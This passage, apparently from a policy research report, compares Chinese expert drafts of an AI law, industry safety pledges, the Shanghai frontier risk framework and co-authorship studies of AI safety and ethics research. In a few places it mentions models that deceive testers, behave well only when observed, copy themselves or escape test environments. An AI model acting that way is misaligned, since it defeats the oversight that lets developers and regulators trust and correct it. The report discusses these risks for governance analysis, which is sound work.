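Zhou's team published the first version in August 2023. It appears in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), credited to a CASS project on China's system for AI ethics review and regulation. According to Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), the lead drafter chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation. Yet the draft begins with national sovereignty and 安全, then covers security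 testing, permits and human control of AI.

Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) came out the next April. The team released version 3.0 at a China Law Society forum in March 2025, according to *Legal Daily*'s *智能向善的新解法* (2025). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), the multilingual edition by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty names.

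The drafting team is unofficial but close to the government. In the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* (2024), the drafters say that their project was government-funded, that the team included legal scholars, industry professionals and staff from government research institutions, and that they were in "constant communication" with regulators. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the team included government advisers on AI legislation.

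Seven authors circulated the Scholars' Draft in March 2024. CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), lists their posts. Six are professors or associate professors, five of them at universities specialising in law. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at CAICT. Judging by these posts, the group included no specialist in controlling advanced models and no ethicist. The Model Law team is larger and more mixed, but its leader is also a lawyer. The drafts are therefore good evidence of how Chinese lawyers sort the field, but they reveal little about what engineers think.

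The two teams do not seem to be rivals. Their leaders contributed to the same journal symposium, Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法*. Six of the seven scholars who wrote the Scholars' Draft took part alongside Zhou Hui. Contributors to a symposium may write their parts separately, so this is weaker evidence of cooperation than a joint research paper. The editors reported continuing disputes over the aims, structure and rules of an AI law, but the debate in the opening section is about 安全 and development, not 安全 and ethics.

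### The drafts side by side

The table compares the first version of the Model Law with the Scholars' Draft.

| Subject | Model Law 1.0 (August 2023) | Scholars' Draft (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics duties | Art. 40: carry out ethics reviews under national rules. Art. 25: a permit requires an ethics review system | Art. 3: prevent and control ethical risks. Art. 42: the 安全 assessment covers whether ethics review took place |
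| 安全 duties | Arts. 33, 34 and 39: test before launch, repair flaws, report incidents, carry out 安全 evaluations | Arts. 41–43 and 47: watch for flaws and attacks, assess risks before launch, report major incidents, stop illegal content |
| Human control | Art. 4: people can always supervise and control AI. Art. 50: people can take over high-risk systems at any time | Art. 9: human supervision and audit. Art. 55: means for users to supervise "critical AI" |
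| Explanation | Art. 36: users may demand one when AI has a large effect on their interests | Art. 35: people significantly affected may demand one, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it redone with human participation |
| Non-discrimination | Arts. 8 and 37: no unreasonable differential treatment; prevent harmful bias in data, design and output | Arts. 5 and 32: no unreasonable differential treatment; avoid discrimination by gender, faith, region, age, ethnicity or economic capacity |
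| Privacy | Art. 14: do not infringe privacy or personal information. Art. 48: delete users' data when a service closes | Art. 34: no analysis of habits, health or credit without consent or another legal ground; no collection of unnecessary data |
| Workers | Art. 14: protect workers' lawful interests | Art. 37: tell workers about AI when they sign a contract; no dismissal based on AI alone; no use of AI to extend hours illegally |
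| Foundation models | Art. 43: manage risks, set rules for those who build on the model, accept outside supervision | Art. 50: models above a certain size are "critical AI". Art. 90: shared liability for misuse the provider knew or should have known about, except with open-source models |
| General-purpose AI | No separate article | Art. 77: value alignment, regular 安全 assessments, reports to the regulator |
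| Regulator | Arts. 12 and 51: a National AI Office | Arts. 58–60: existing departments under a coordination mechanism |
| Largest fine | Art. 61: RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue | Art. 82: RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

The Scholars' Draft, by Zhang's group, goes into far more detail about the people AI affects than the first version of the Model Law. Under the Model Law, a warehouse worker marked for dismissal by software could appeal to a general duty to protect workers. Under the Scholars' Draft, his employer could not dismiss him on the software's decision alone, and he could ask for an explanation. By version 3.0 of the Model Law, Zhou's team had added clauses on end users' rights and protection for whistleblowers.

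Much of Chapter III of the Scholars' Draft covers equality, privacy, explanation and workers' rights, which an English-speaking reader would call AI ethics. The chapter is titled "Protection of Users' Rights and Interests", and the word "ethics" does not appear in the translation of it. Zhang and colleagues use "ethics" mainly for a general principle and a review procedure. They separate people's rights from companies' duties, a division that does not match the American one between ethics and safety.

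The Model Law's Article 14 is closer to the CAC's chatbot rules. Its first item bans content that incites subversion or separatism, and its third protects workers, consumers and privacy.

### Special oversight and value alignment

Both teams wanted stricter rules for the most important systems. Zhou's team proposed a "negative list" of products that companies would need a permit to develop or offer. Companies would file other products with the government after launch. Permit applicants would have to show, among other things, that they had expert staff for 安全 and human supervision, an ethics review system and an emergency plan.

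The state AI regulator would compile the list based on how important a system is and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. This test covers "security" in the engineer's sense and is poorly suited to a model that resists its own developers without an outside attacker, although the human-control articles would still apply to such a model.

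Makers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, would have extra duties under the Model Law whether or not they were on the list. They would have to set up a supervisory body made up mostly of outsiders and publish a yearly social responsibility report. Zhou's team seems to have adapted these duties from the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires much the same of large internet platforms.

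Zhang's group used a category called critical AI, which covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects someone's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The group left that level blank. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers and providers of critical AI would appoint a person responsible for protection, assess 安全 risks at least once a year and prepare an emergency plan, which might include shutting the system down. Regulators would inspect at random and organise drills.

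The same rules would apply to a system that decides who gets parole and to a very large language model. The risk assessment covers bias, effects on the public and on individuals, ethics review, and whether the safeguards are adequate. It does not mention weapons or models that deceive their testers, so an assessor who kept to the four items would probably learn more about a model's biases than about whether it follows instructions.

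Article 77 goes further and would require developers of general-purpose AI to ensure 安全 and trustworthiness "through value alignment and other technical means". They would also have to assess their systems regularly according to risk and capability, make them easier to explain, and report the results to the regulator. CAICT's early white paper had treated keeping AI consistent with human values as a task for ethics, whereas Article 77 treats it as a technique for achieving 安全. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) identified this clause and the special oversight of foundation models as the drafts' provisions on AI safety. Concordia had also organised the translation of the first Model Law, so a group concerned with frontier risk was spreading a text that an ethics project had produced.

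However, the clause is short, and Zhang's group did not say whose values a system should follow or how a regulator would check that it does. They define general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields, a definition that could cover many existing chatbots. They put the clause in a chapter on special uses, after driverless cars and credit scoring.

The English translation makes Article 77 look more different from the rest of the draft than it is. CSET's translators write "security risk assessment" in the articles on company duties and "safety assessments" in Article 77. They explain that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security" and that they chose between the two case by case. An English reader could easily take the draft for a cybersecurity law with one AI safety clause added at the end.

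The Scholars' Draft's largest gap for frontier risk is that it exempts scientific research on AI and free and open-source AI. A laboratory could presumably train and study a dangerous model without any duty to align it, and a company could avoid the law by giving the model away. The open-source exemption matters because leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release their models openly. In a May 2025 essay, Zhang and He Jiaxin proposed limiting this exemption. According to AI Safety in China, it would cover only non-profit projects that disclose more than the model's weights (its trained parameters), have no backdoors and include safeguards against misuse. The newsletter doubted that developers could monitor or patch models that other people had already downloaded.

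The Model Law, written by Zhou's team, does cover research and development, and would require permits for listed systems before work begins. Its second version reduces or removes liability for open-source providers who can prove that their governance is strict enough. The Model Law would do more than the Scholars' Draft about a dangerous model still in the laboratory, even though its first version has no alignment clause.

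### Chapters, regulators and penalties

Neither the Model Law nor the Scholars' Draft has a separate chapter on ethics or 安全. Under the Model Law, companies should carry out 安全 evaluations (Article 39) and ethics reviews (Article 40) under the relevant national rules. These are two procedures, but the articles are identical except for the task, so companies have the same kind of duty to complete each. The Scholars' Draft makes ethics review an item in the 安全 assessment. MIIT's 2026 measures later did something similar by letting some 安全 filings replace the second ethics review.

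The teams differed more over regulators. Zhou's National AI Office would organise standards for both ethics and 安全, whereas MIIT now leads on ethics and the CAC on most of 安全. Zhang's group kept the existing ministries in charge of their own fields and had the coordination mechanism write detailed rules on ethics review, data labelling and critical AI. They also proposed an expert committee of specialists in technology, law, ethics, social science and medicine to support work on AI 安全, which would give ethicists a statutory role in advising on it.

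The Scholars' Draft also penalises 安全 and 伦理 violations under the same clause, which covers anybody who unlawfully develops, provides or uses AI. An employer who let software dismiss people and a developer who concealed a serious 安全 incident would face the same scale of fines, though regulators would consider the severity of each case.

The Model Law's general penalty clause covers Articles 34 to 51, which include fairness, 安全 evaluation and ethics review. It omits Article 14, which protects workers and privacy, and the testing duty in Article 33. These omissions may be drafting errors, since the penalty article on working without a permit also seems to cite the wrong provision, the article on public requests for clarification. Either way, the omissions affect both 安全 and ethics.

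Laws are supposed to be comprehensive, which explains some of this unity. The unity is still more informative than TC260's list, because the drafters could have created an ethics authority with its own powers and chose not to.

### Where legislation stands

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both included preparing a draft AI law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. In May 2025 the State Council dropped the words "AI Law" and promised only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang argued in two newspaper essays that officials had changed their approach but not given up. She expected them to add AI clauses to other laws, such as the one on road traffic, issue small and fast rules, and turn to a comprehensive law later.

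Others still wanted a single law. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that Quan Heng and several other NPC deputies proposed one at that year's session, and that the NPC's website reposted a front-page *Legal Daily* story about it in June.

Instead, the legislature added its article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The first paragraph, as translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, covers both ethical norms and 安全 supervision in a single sentence about what the state will do. But it gives companies no duties, names no regulator and sets no fine, so it settles none of the questions the two teams had to take a position on.

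Zou Xuegeng, who teaches at Zhang's university, wrote the article that Cowhig translated. He reads the provision as treating AI as more than a source of risk but still subject to regulation. He also mentions the Supreme People's Court's opinions of 7 September 2026 on AI disputes, which clarify how judges should handle face-swapping and voice cloning. For now, ministries and courts are working out the details.

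By April 2026 the law firm Han Kun considered China's system of AI rules basically complete without an AI law. It listed seven sets of departmental rules, one still a draft, including the ethics review measures alongside rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and humanlike chatbots. Wang Yi, a legal scholar at CASS, disagrees in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), arguing that scattered provisions leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang wants a dedicated law with trustworthiness as its purpose.

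*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the June issue of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reports that China has since said it will step up research on AI legislation and move ahead with drafting. The government does not appear to have published a bill. The essay is sceptical of early, strict regulation, which it attributes to public anxiety about discrimination, privacy, unclear responsibility, jobs and, in the longer term, loss of control. It treats these worries as a single mood that lawmakers should resist. Opponents of a view tend to lump its supporters together, but this description fits the pattern in official speech, where officials weigh both ethics and 安全 against development.

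## Company ethics committees and safety commitments

Without waiting for an AI law, some Chinese companies have set up ethics committees, and many of the largest have pledged to an industry alliance that they will form 安全 teams and test their models. A company could assign ethics and 安全 work to the same people, but companies publish little about who does what, and most of the useful detail concerns Alibaba.

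### Ethics committees

In July 2021 Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, announced an AI Governance Laboratory with 120 researchers, according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021). The state's general measures on ethics review came more than two years later. The laboratory worked on over 200 AI applications inside and outside Alibaba's businesses. It studied algorithmic fairness, interpretability and adversarial learning, which uses deliberately misleading inputs to make models more robust. A month before the announcement, it had released a benchmark for attacks and defences with Tsinghua University. Researchers on fairness and researchers on attacks worked in the same unit, though none of this work concerned frontier risk.

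Alibaba apparently set up its ethics committee in 2022, after the Party's opinions on science ethics and before the 2023 measures required committees in sensitive fields. The company gave the committee six guiding principles and told it to design and carry out an ethical framework, with rules and accountability for areas including algorithms and privacy, according to *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics* on Alizila, the company's own news site. Seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy joined staff from Alibaba's legal and compliance teams and its research division, DAMO Academy. The 2026 measures now require a similar mix.

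The committee's decisions since then are much harder to establish. There are few detailed public accounts of a Chinese company's ethics committee stopping or changing a project. Confidentiality may be part of the reason, since projects under review are often trade secrets, and the state's rules do not require anyone to publish decisions. Without such accounts, outsiders cannot tell whether a committee refuses one project in ten or approves everything.

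The committees attributed to Tencent, Baidu, Ant Group, SenseTime and Megvii are also hard to assess, because a list of principles shows little about what a committee does. CAICT's January 2026 report names Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that have set up organisations for AI 安全 governance, but gives no founding dates, members or remits. Because the report uses the word 安全, CAICT may not be referring to the companies' ethics committees.

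Company documents also use "ethics" to mean honest business conduct. On its page *Business integrity*, Alibaba describes a code of conduct that covers business ethics, the choice of trustworthy partners, data security and privacy, and says that every employee must pass an exam on it each year. The board's Compliance and Risk Committee and its Sustainability Committee oversee these matters. The same page reports that the Qwen models were among the first to gain "enhanced-level" certification under the national standard for generative AI 安全. A researcher counting mentions of ethics in company reports would include rules on honest dealing along with anything about algorithms.

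### The AI Safety Commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT drafted these commitments, the main voluntary promises on 安全, through the alliance. The alliance takes guidance from MIIT, which also leads on ethics review.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names eight of the signatories: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also lists Tencent in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) adds ByteDance. These ten include most of China's best-known model developers.

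There were six pledges in December 2024. CAICT and several research institutes announced an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with a seventh pledge and more on frontier risk. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, carries the full text in both languages. The companies promise to:

1. appoint someone responsible for 安全, form specialist teams, set their own risk baselines and manage risk throughout a system's life, including when they release a model openly;
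2. have a dedicated team attack each model before its release or update, and test large models in settings such as medicine, finance and law;
3. protect training data against poisoning, and keep trade secrets and users' private information from leaking through the model;
4. test the hardware and software that run their models for weaknesses, and prepare an emergency response;
5. tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry;
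6. carry out research on frontier 安全 and guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk settings;
7. cooperate internationally on 安全 governance and help the public to learn AI skills.

In the English title the drafters translated the single word 安全 as "Security and Safety".

The seven pledges do not contain the word 伦理 or mention discrimination, and they treat privacy as a matter of data protection. The closest they come to a promise about jobs is the skills training in the last pledge, which the drafters present as a way to close the gap between people who can use AI and people who cannot. The pledges also leave out loss of control. The sixth concerns people who misuse AI, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues call it only "a possible nod" to catastrophic misuse. The December version did single out agents and robots as subjects for frontier research, and its signatories promised "alignment checks"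 as part of continuous testing.

Most of the pledges would therefore suit a cybersecurity department. English-speaking ethics researchers would find little in them about fairness, and frontier-risk researchers would find no capability that obliges a company to stop. Under the first pledge, each company sets its own risk baselines, and the text does not specify what must happen if a model exceeds them.

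According to Concordia AI, CAICT later asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their 安全 teams and the datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done. In its January 2026 report, CAICT counted 43 practices across the first six pledges, including team structures, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. This averages fewer than three per company, although CAICT may have published only the examples it considered typical.

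By January 2026 the safety commitments had 22 signatories. This is consistent with Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, who write that five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the updated version. Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek and others signed the update.

All these disclosures come from the companies themselves. In January 2026, CAICT suggested that trial environments and cooperation with third parties could later confirm that the disclosures are true and that the measures work, so it evidently did not think anyone had fully checked them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network of research institutes that launched the July version, was poorly placed to check them. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) point out in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own in October 2025.

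The pledges may matter more than their wording suggests. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025) reports that working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, wrote recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happens again, a company that has already built a testing team will find the new rules easier to meet.

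### Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

Seven months before the Chinese commitments, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the only Chinese AI developer among them. Singer writes that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms, and that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

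Zhipu promised more in Seoul than it did under the Chinese commitments. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish frameworks that explain how they assess severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that Chinese officials wanted to show support for AI after their earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have looked too restrictive.

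In February 2025 the British government updated its list of signatories, and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese companies, including MiniMax. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories that spring.

In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though they noted that compliance elsewhere was also "patchy". Zhipu's signature is weak evidence that its engineers were working on loss of control in 2024. It does show that someone senior in the company was willing to publicly accept the idea of an intolerable risk when DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had not.

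### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework is the kind of document that the Seoul signatories had promised, but it was published as a model for other developers to adopt.

The framework sets two lines for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches it should add protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it may have to restrict further development or release. One red line for biology is a model that makes it easier to obtain and spread harmful agents. The framework recommends testing for this with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions and tasks about biological knowledge. Developers should also try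 to predict a model's abilities before training it, and keep monitoring it after release.

The laboratory then applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models, and described the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). For each risk, the researchers considered the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is more worrying if anybody can download it than if one hospital runs it on a closed network, and more worrying still if the person asking already has a laboratory.

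The report covered seven areas of risk, among them attacks on computer systems, biological and chemical harm, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, and AI that carries out its own research without control. Persuasion is the only one of these that an English-speaking ethicist would be likely to study. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February 2026 as version 1.5 and covered five areas. All 21 people who signed it give Shanghai AI Laboratory as their affiliation.

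The Shanghai framework is therefore much closer to what Americans call AI safety than the industry commitments are, and it leaves present harms to others. Its team is a good candidate for a distinct group of frontier-risk specialists in China, if one exists. But one would expect any large laboratory to have specialised teams, and these documents contain no complaints about people who work on discrimination or privacy.

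### How far Chinese companies test for dangerous capabilities

Elmgren and colleagues call the laboratory's evaluations a significant step forward. They write that before July 2025 Chinese institutions had paid limited attention to risks such as strategic deception and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also say Chinese testing was still far less developed than work in Britain and the United States. The Shanghai team drew on British and American work, and ran its tests with Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute.

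Commercial developers disclose much less. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to attack computer systems, but has not published the results. A company that runs such tests must have staff who know how, so comparing the safety and ethics communities by publications alone would undercount the people in Chinese companies who work on frontier risk.

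CAICT, an outside body, has tested companies' models. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two high risk. One concern was how often someone without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code.

CAICT's January 2026 report advises companies to set limits for both legal red lines and frontier risk. Its example for legal red lines is Alibaba, which checks products for personal information, content 安全, model 安全 and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risk is OpenAI. On tests for models that behave well only when observed, it cites Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. CAICT knows Chinese industry better than most, so it would presumably have cited a Chinese frontier risk policy if it had a good example. The report predates the summer's escapes from test environments.

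Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain a "frontier safety policy", in which a company announces beforehand which capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take at each threshold. They argue that this would fit China's existing emergency system, whose four phases are prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A frontier safety policy belongs to the first two, and they compare it to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. The government's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI 安全 incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, so officials would not have to create a new category. Such policies remain voluntary in China, whereas California has required large developers to publish and follow them since January 2026.

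The proposal appeared at FAccT, one of the two main English-language conferences for AI ethics. Two of its six authors are at Tsinghua, one is at Tongji, one at Fudan, one at Williams College in the United States and one at Oxford. The paper brought weapons and runaway AI to an audience that mostly studies fairness and accountability, which is slight evidence that the safety and ethics literatures are not separate.

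### Same staff or separate units

CAICT gives the most direct account of where companies put this work. It writes that in large firms AI 安全 usually belongs to one business department, although managing AI systems involves information technology, research, legal and compliance staff across the company. The department then struggles to coordinate the others, a problem CAICT sums up as a small department failing to move a big group. CAICT does not explain where ethics committees fit, but it recommends that companies bring their in-house experts on algorithms, data and ethics into a single team, which suggests that most have not yet done so.

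Safety and ethics work overlap at least somewhat at Alibaba. Fu Hongyu is head researcher of its ethics committee and also directs the AI Governance Center at AliResearch, the company's policy institute, according to a University of Hong Kong biography (HKU, 2025). He has written a report called *AI Security as A Global Public Good* and another on sustainable development and AI governance. He therefore represents Alibaba on both subjects to academics and officials. But Fu works on policy and regulation, and his two posts do not show whether the engineers who test Qwen for weaknesses ever meet the philosophers on the committee.

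In testing, however, the rules require 安全 staff to deal with some of the ethicists' subject matter. A company's filing tests must cover discrimination and privacy. The industry alliance's own benchmark, which CAICT started with more than 30 organisations, also combines legal red lines, data 安全 and social ethics, and uses over a million test items. This testing is narrow, though. Marking a chatbot's answer as discriminatory takes a different skill from deciding whether the company should build a hiring tool at all, which is the sort of question an ethics committee should consider.

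A company could have a 安全 department that checks for bias every week, an ethics committee that meets a few times a year, and a handful of researchers who test for deception and publish nothing. Five people could also do all of this work, which seems more likely in a start-up. The company's published principles and pledges would look much the same in either case.

For some companies, comparing the names in two sets of records could show how many people serve on both the 安全 team and the ethics committee. The disclosures of July 2025 include the structure of 安全 teams, and the state's ethics rules require organisations to register their committees on a national platform. However, the rules do not require the government to publish the committee records, and a company that describes its 安全 team to CAICT need not name everyone in it.

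## Research papers and benchmarks: who writes with whom, and on what

Companies publish little about who serves on their 安全 teams and ethics committees, but research papers list their authors, so anyone with enough papers can map who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller did this for English-language AI conferences. Nobody seems to have done the same for Chinese authors or Chinese-language journals, though a study in Chinese could easily have gone unnoticed abroad.

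### The English-language network

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard any whose main subject was neither. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper safety or ethics if it matched keywords from only that list, and mixed if it matched both, as 609 did. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then dropped authors with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

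In this network, 83.1% of ties joined two people from the same group. This share measures homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself.

That number means little unless it is compared with what chance would produce. Suppose 70% of authors work on ethics, 30% work on safety, and everyone picks co-authors at random. Then 49% of pairs would be two ethics authors (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% would be two safety authors (0.3 × 0.3), so 58% of ties would fall inside a group by chance. A measured 60% would therefore be almost no evidence of separation.

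In the real network the groups were closer in size, with safety making up 55% of the authors whose papers were all on one side. Chance would therefore put about half of the ties inside a group, well below the actual 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties were with other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties were with other ethics authors. Out of every 100 ties, this works out to about 47 inside safety, 36 inside ethics and 17 between the two.

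The separation is weaker than these figures suggest, because 51.0% of the 4,564 authors had written papers on both safety and ethics. An author with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, so each of the 17 cross ties must involve at least one author who had worked on both. The calculation seems to allow for only two groups, so these mixed authors were probably counted with the side they leaned towards.

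The result is also partly circular, because an author's label and her ties both come from her papers. Five people who wrote two safety papers together and nothing else would count as five safety authors with ten ties inside safety. Any two subjects would show something similar, even if there were no dispute between their researchers, as with speech recognition and medical imaging. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the ties at random, and their 83.1% was far higher. But shuffling also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers, so it does not correct for the circularity.

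The same random networks also weaken their finding that contact between the two sides depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% with the labels shuffled. Most of this dependence comes from a few researchers having many co-authors, which is true of most fields.

Their measure of distance also gives a mixed result. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so on this measure ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other.

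So the English-speaking fields are separate, though less so than the headline number alone would lead readers to think. The study does not break the network down by country. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chinese institutions produced 17.5% of the 2021 papers at NeurIPS, one of the 12 conferences. Chinese authors must therefore be in the network, but the published figures don't show whether they were more or less divided than the Americans.

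### Chinese and American citations

It would be risky to assume that Chinese researchers are divided between safety and ethics in the same way as American ones, because the two groups cite each other surprisingly little, even when they attend the same conference. Zhao and colleagues sorted NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021 by the region of the authors' institutions and counted citations between regions. Chinese papers made up 34% of the dataset but received only 9% of American citations, while American papers made up 60% and received 34% of Chinese citations. American papers cited European papers more than Chinese ones, although the dataset had six times as many Chinese papers.

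The figures are rough. The team started with 9,460 papers and ended with 1,792. They discarded 43% because a database of authors had no information on them. They also removed the laboratories of multinational companies such as Google and Tencent, and any paper whose authors worked in more than one region. The last step excluded the people most likely to cite across the divide. Some cited papers dated from years when China published less, and citation habits may have changed since 2021, when Chinese models were much less prominent.

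Zhao and colleagues did not compare safety with ethics, but some of their examples concern ethics. Duke University withdrew a set of videos for tracking people across cameras because its researchers had filmed students without asking for their consent, but researchers in China kept using it. When NeurIPS first published a draft code of ethics, none of its authors was based in Asia, and few Chinese researchers attended the ethics conference FAccT.

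This suggests that Chinese engineers heard little of the American argument between ethics and safety, and so had less reason to take sides. It also shows why a count of papers at international conferences would miss most Chinese work on ethics, much of which is in Chinese journals.

### Chinese journal articles on AI ethics

Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, reviewed 262 Chinese articles on AI ethics. Zhu searched the main Chinese academic database for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics") in journals from the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, from 2011 to 2020, and read the results line by line to record which issues each article discussed. The search returned 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020, so the review mostly covers one year, well before ChatGPT.

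| Concern | Times recorded | What the articles discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Intrusion into private life, including surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Charging customers different prices for the same product, unequal access to AI, monopolies |
| Agency | 88 | Whether AI could be a moral agent, and what would happen if it surpassed people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Who is to blame when, for example, a driverless car causes an accident |
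| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, and threats to national security |
| Freedom | 49 | Narrowing access to different opinions, and pressure to conform |
| Autonomy | 42 | Excessive dependence on AI |
| Unemployment | 41 | Job losses |
| Legality | 39 | The status of AI in criminal and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms that nobody can explain |

Privacy and equality come first, as they might in an English-language review. The third concern is superintelligence and the future position of human beings. English-speaking readers would expect to find it under AI safety, but here it appears in the same journals and under the same search term as price discrimination. The category is broad enough to include whether a person could marry an AI, so the figure of 88 is not a count of articles on loss of control.

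Zhu describes two groups of scholars. One wrote about regulating existing systems, and the other about a distant future in which AI might be a moral agent. The sharpest disagreement was within the second group. Some insisted that human beings must remain at the centre of ethics, while others thought that Chinese traditions offered a less human-centred view. Song Bing, for example, argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism all have less human-centred roots. Zhu does not report any quarrel between the two groups, but also does not show how many people wrote about both subjects or whether the groups cited each other.

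The solutions were more practical than the questions. Of the 262 articles, 166 proposed solutions. The most common was structural reform (73), which included ethics review committees, audits of algorithms and penalties for misuse. Legislation (69) came next, then ethical principles (52), and international cooperation (23) was the least common. The state later adopted several of these ideas, but Zhu doubts that this shows the articles had influence, since the government was tightening its control of technology companies anyway.

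The articles used mostly foreign examples of harm. They mentioned Google 41 times, Facebook 32 times and Microsoft 21 times, against 8 for ByteDance, 7 for the dating company Momo and 5 for Baidu. They included very little on government uses such as facial recognition. CAICT's January 2026 report also uses mostly foreign cases. Zhu suggests that scholars may have been avoiding controversy, or that journals may have rejected criticism of Chinese cases. Either would make Chinese scholars look less critical of present harms in print than they are in private.

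Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the natural sciences or engineering, so Chinese social scientists and philosophers were discussing both discrimination and superintelligence almost entirely without engineers. Zhu treats this as a gap in the debate, and it probably is one, but the sample came from a social science index, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A computer scientist working on biased algorithms would be more likely to publish elsewhere, and might not use the word 伦理.

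Engineers publish their own research on frontier risk. Concordia AI's May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months. Their subjects included the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for whether models seek power. Eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of the papers. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, but they show that a cluster of specialists existed by early 2024.

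These two bodies of work are probably quite separate, but they are divided by discipline and language. This division differs from the American one because both sides included people worried about the distant future.

### What Chinese benchmarks put together

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing models, and its authors have to decide which risks belong in it. One of the broadest Chinese examples is by Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Twenty of the 21 authors are at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. They sort 94 kinds of risk into 20 categories, in three layers:

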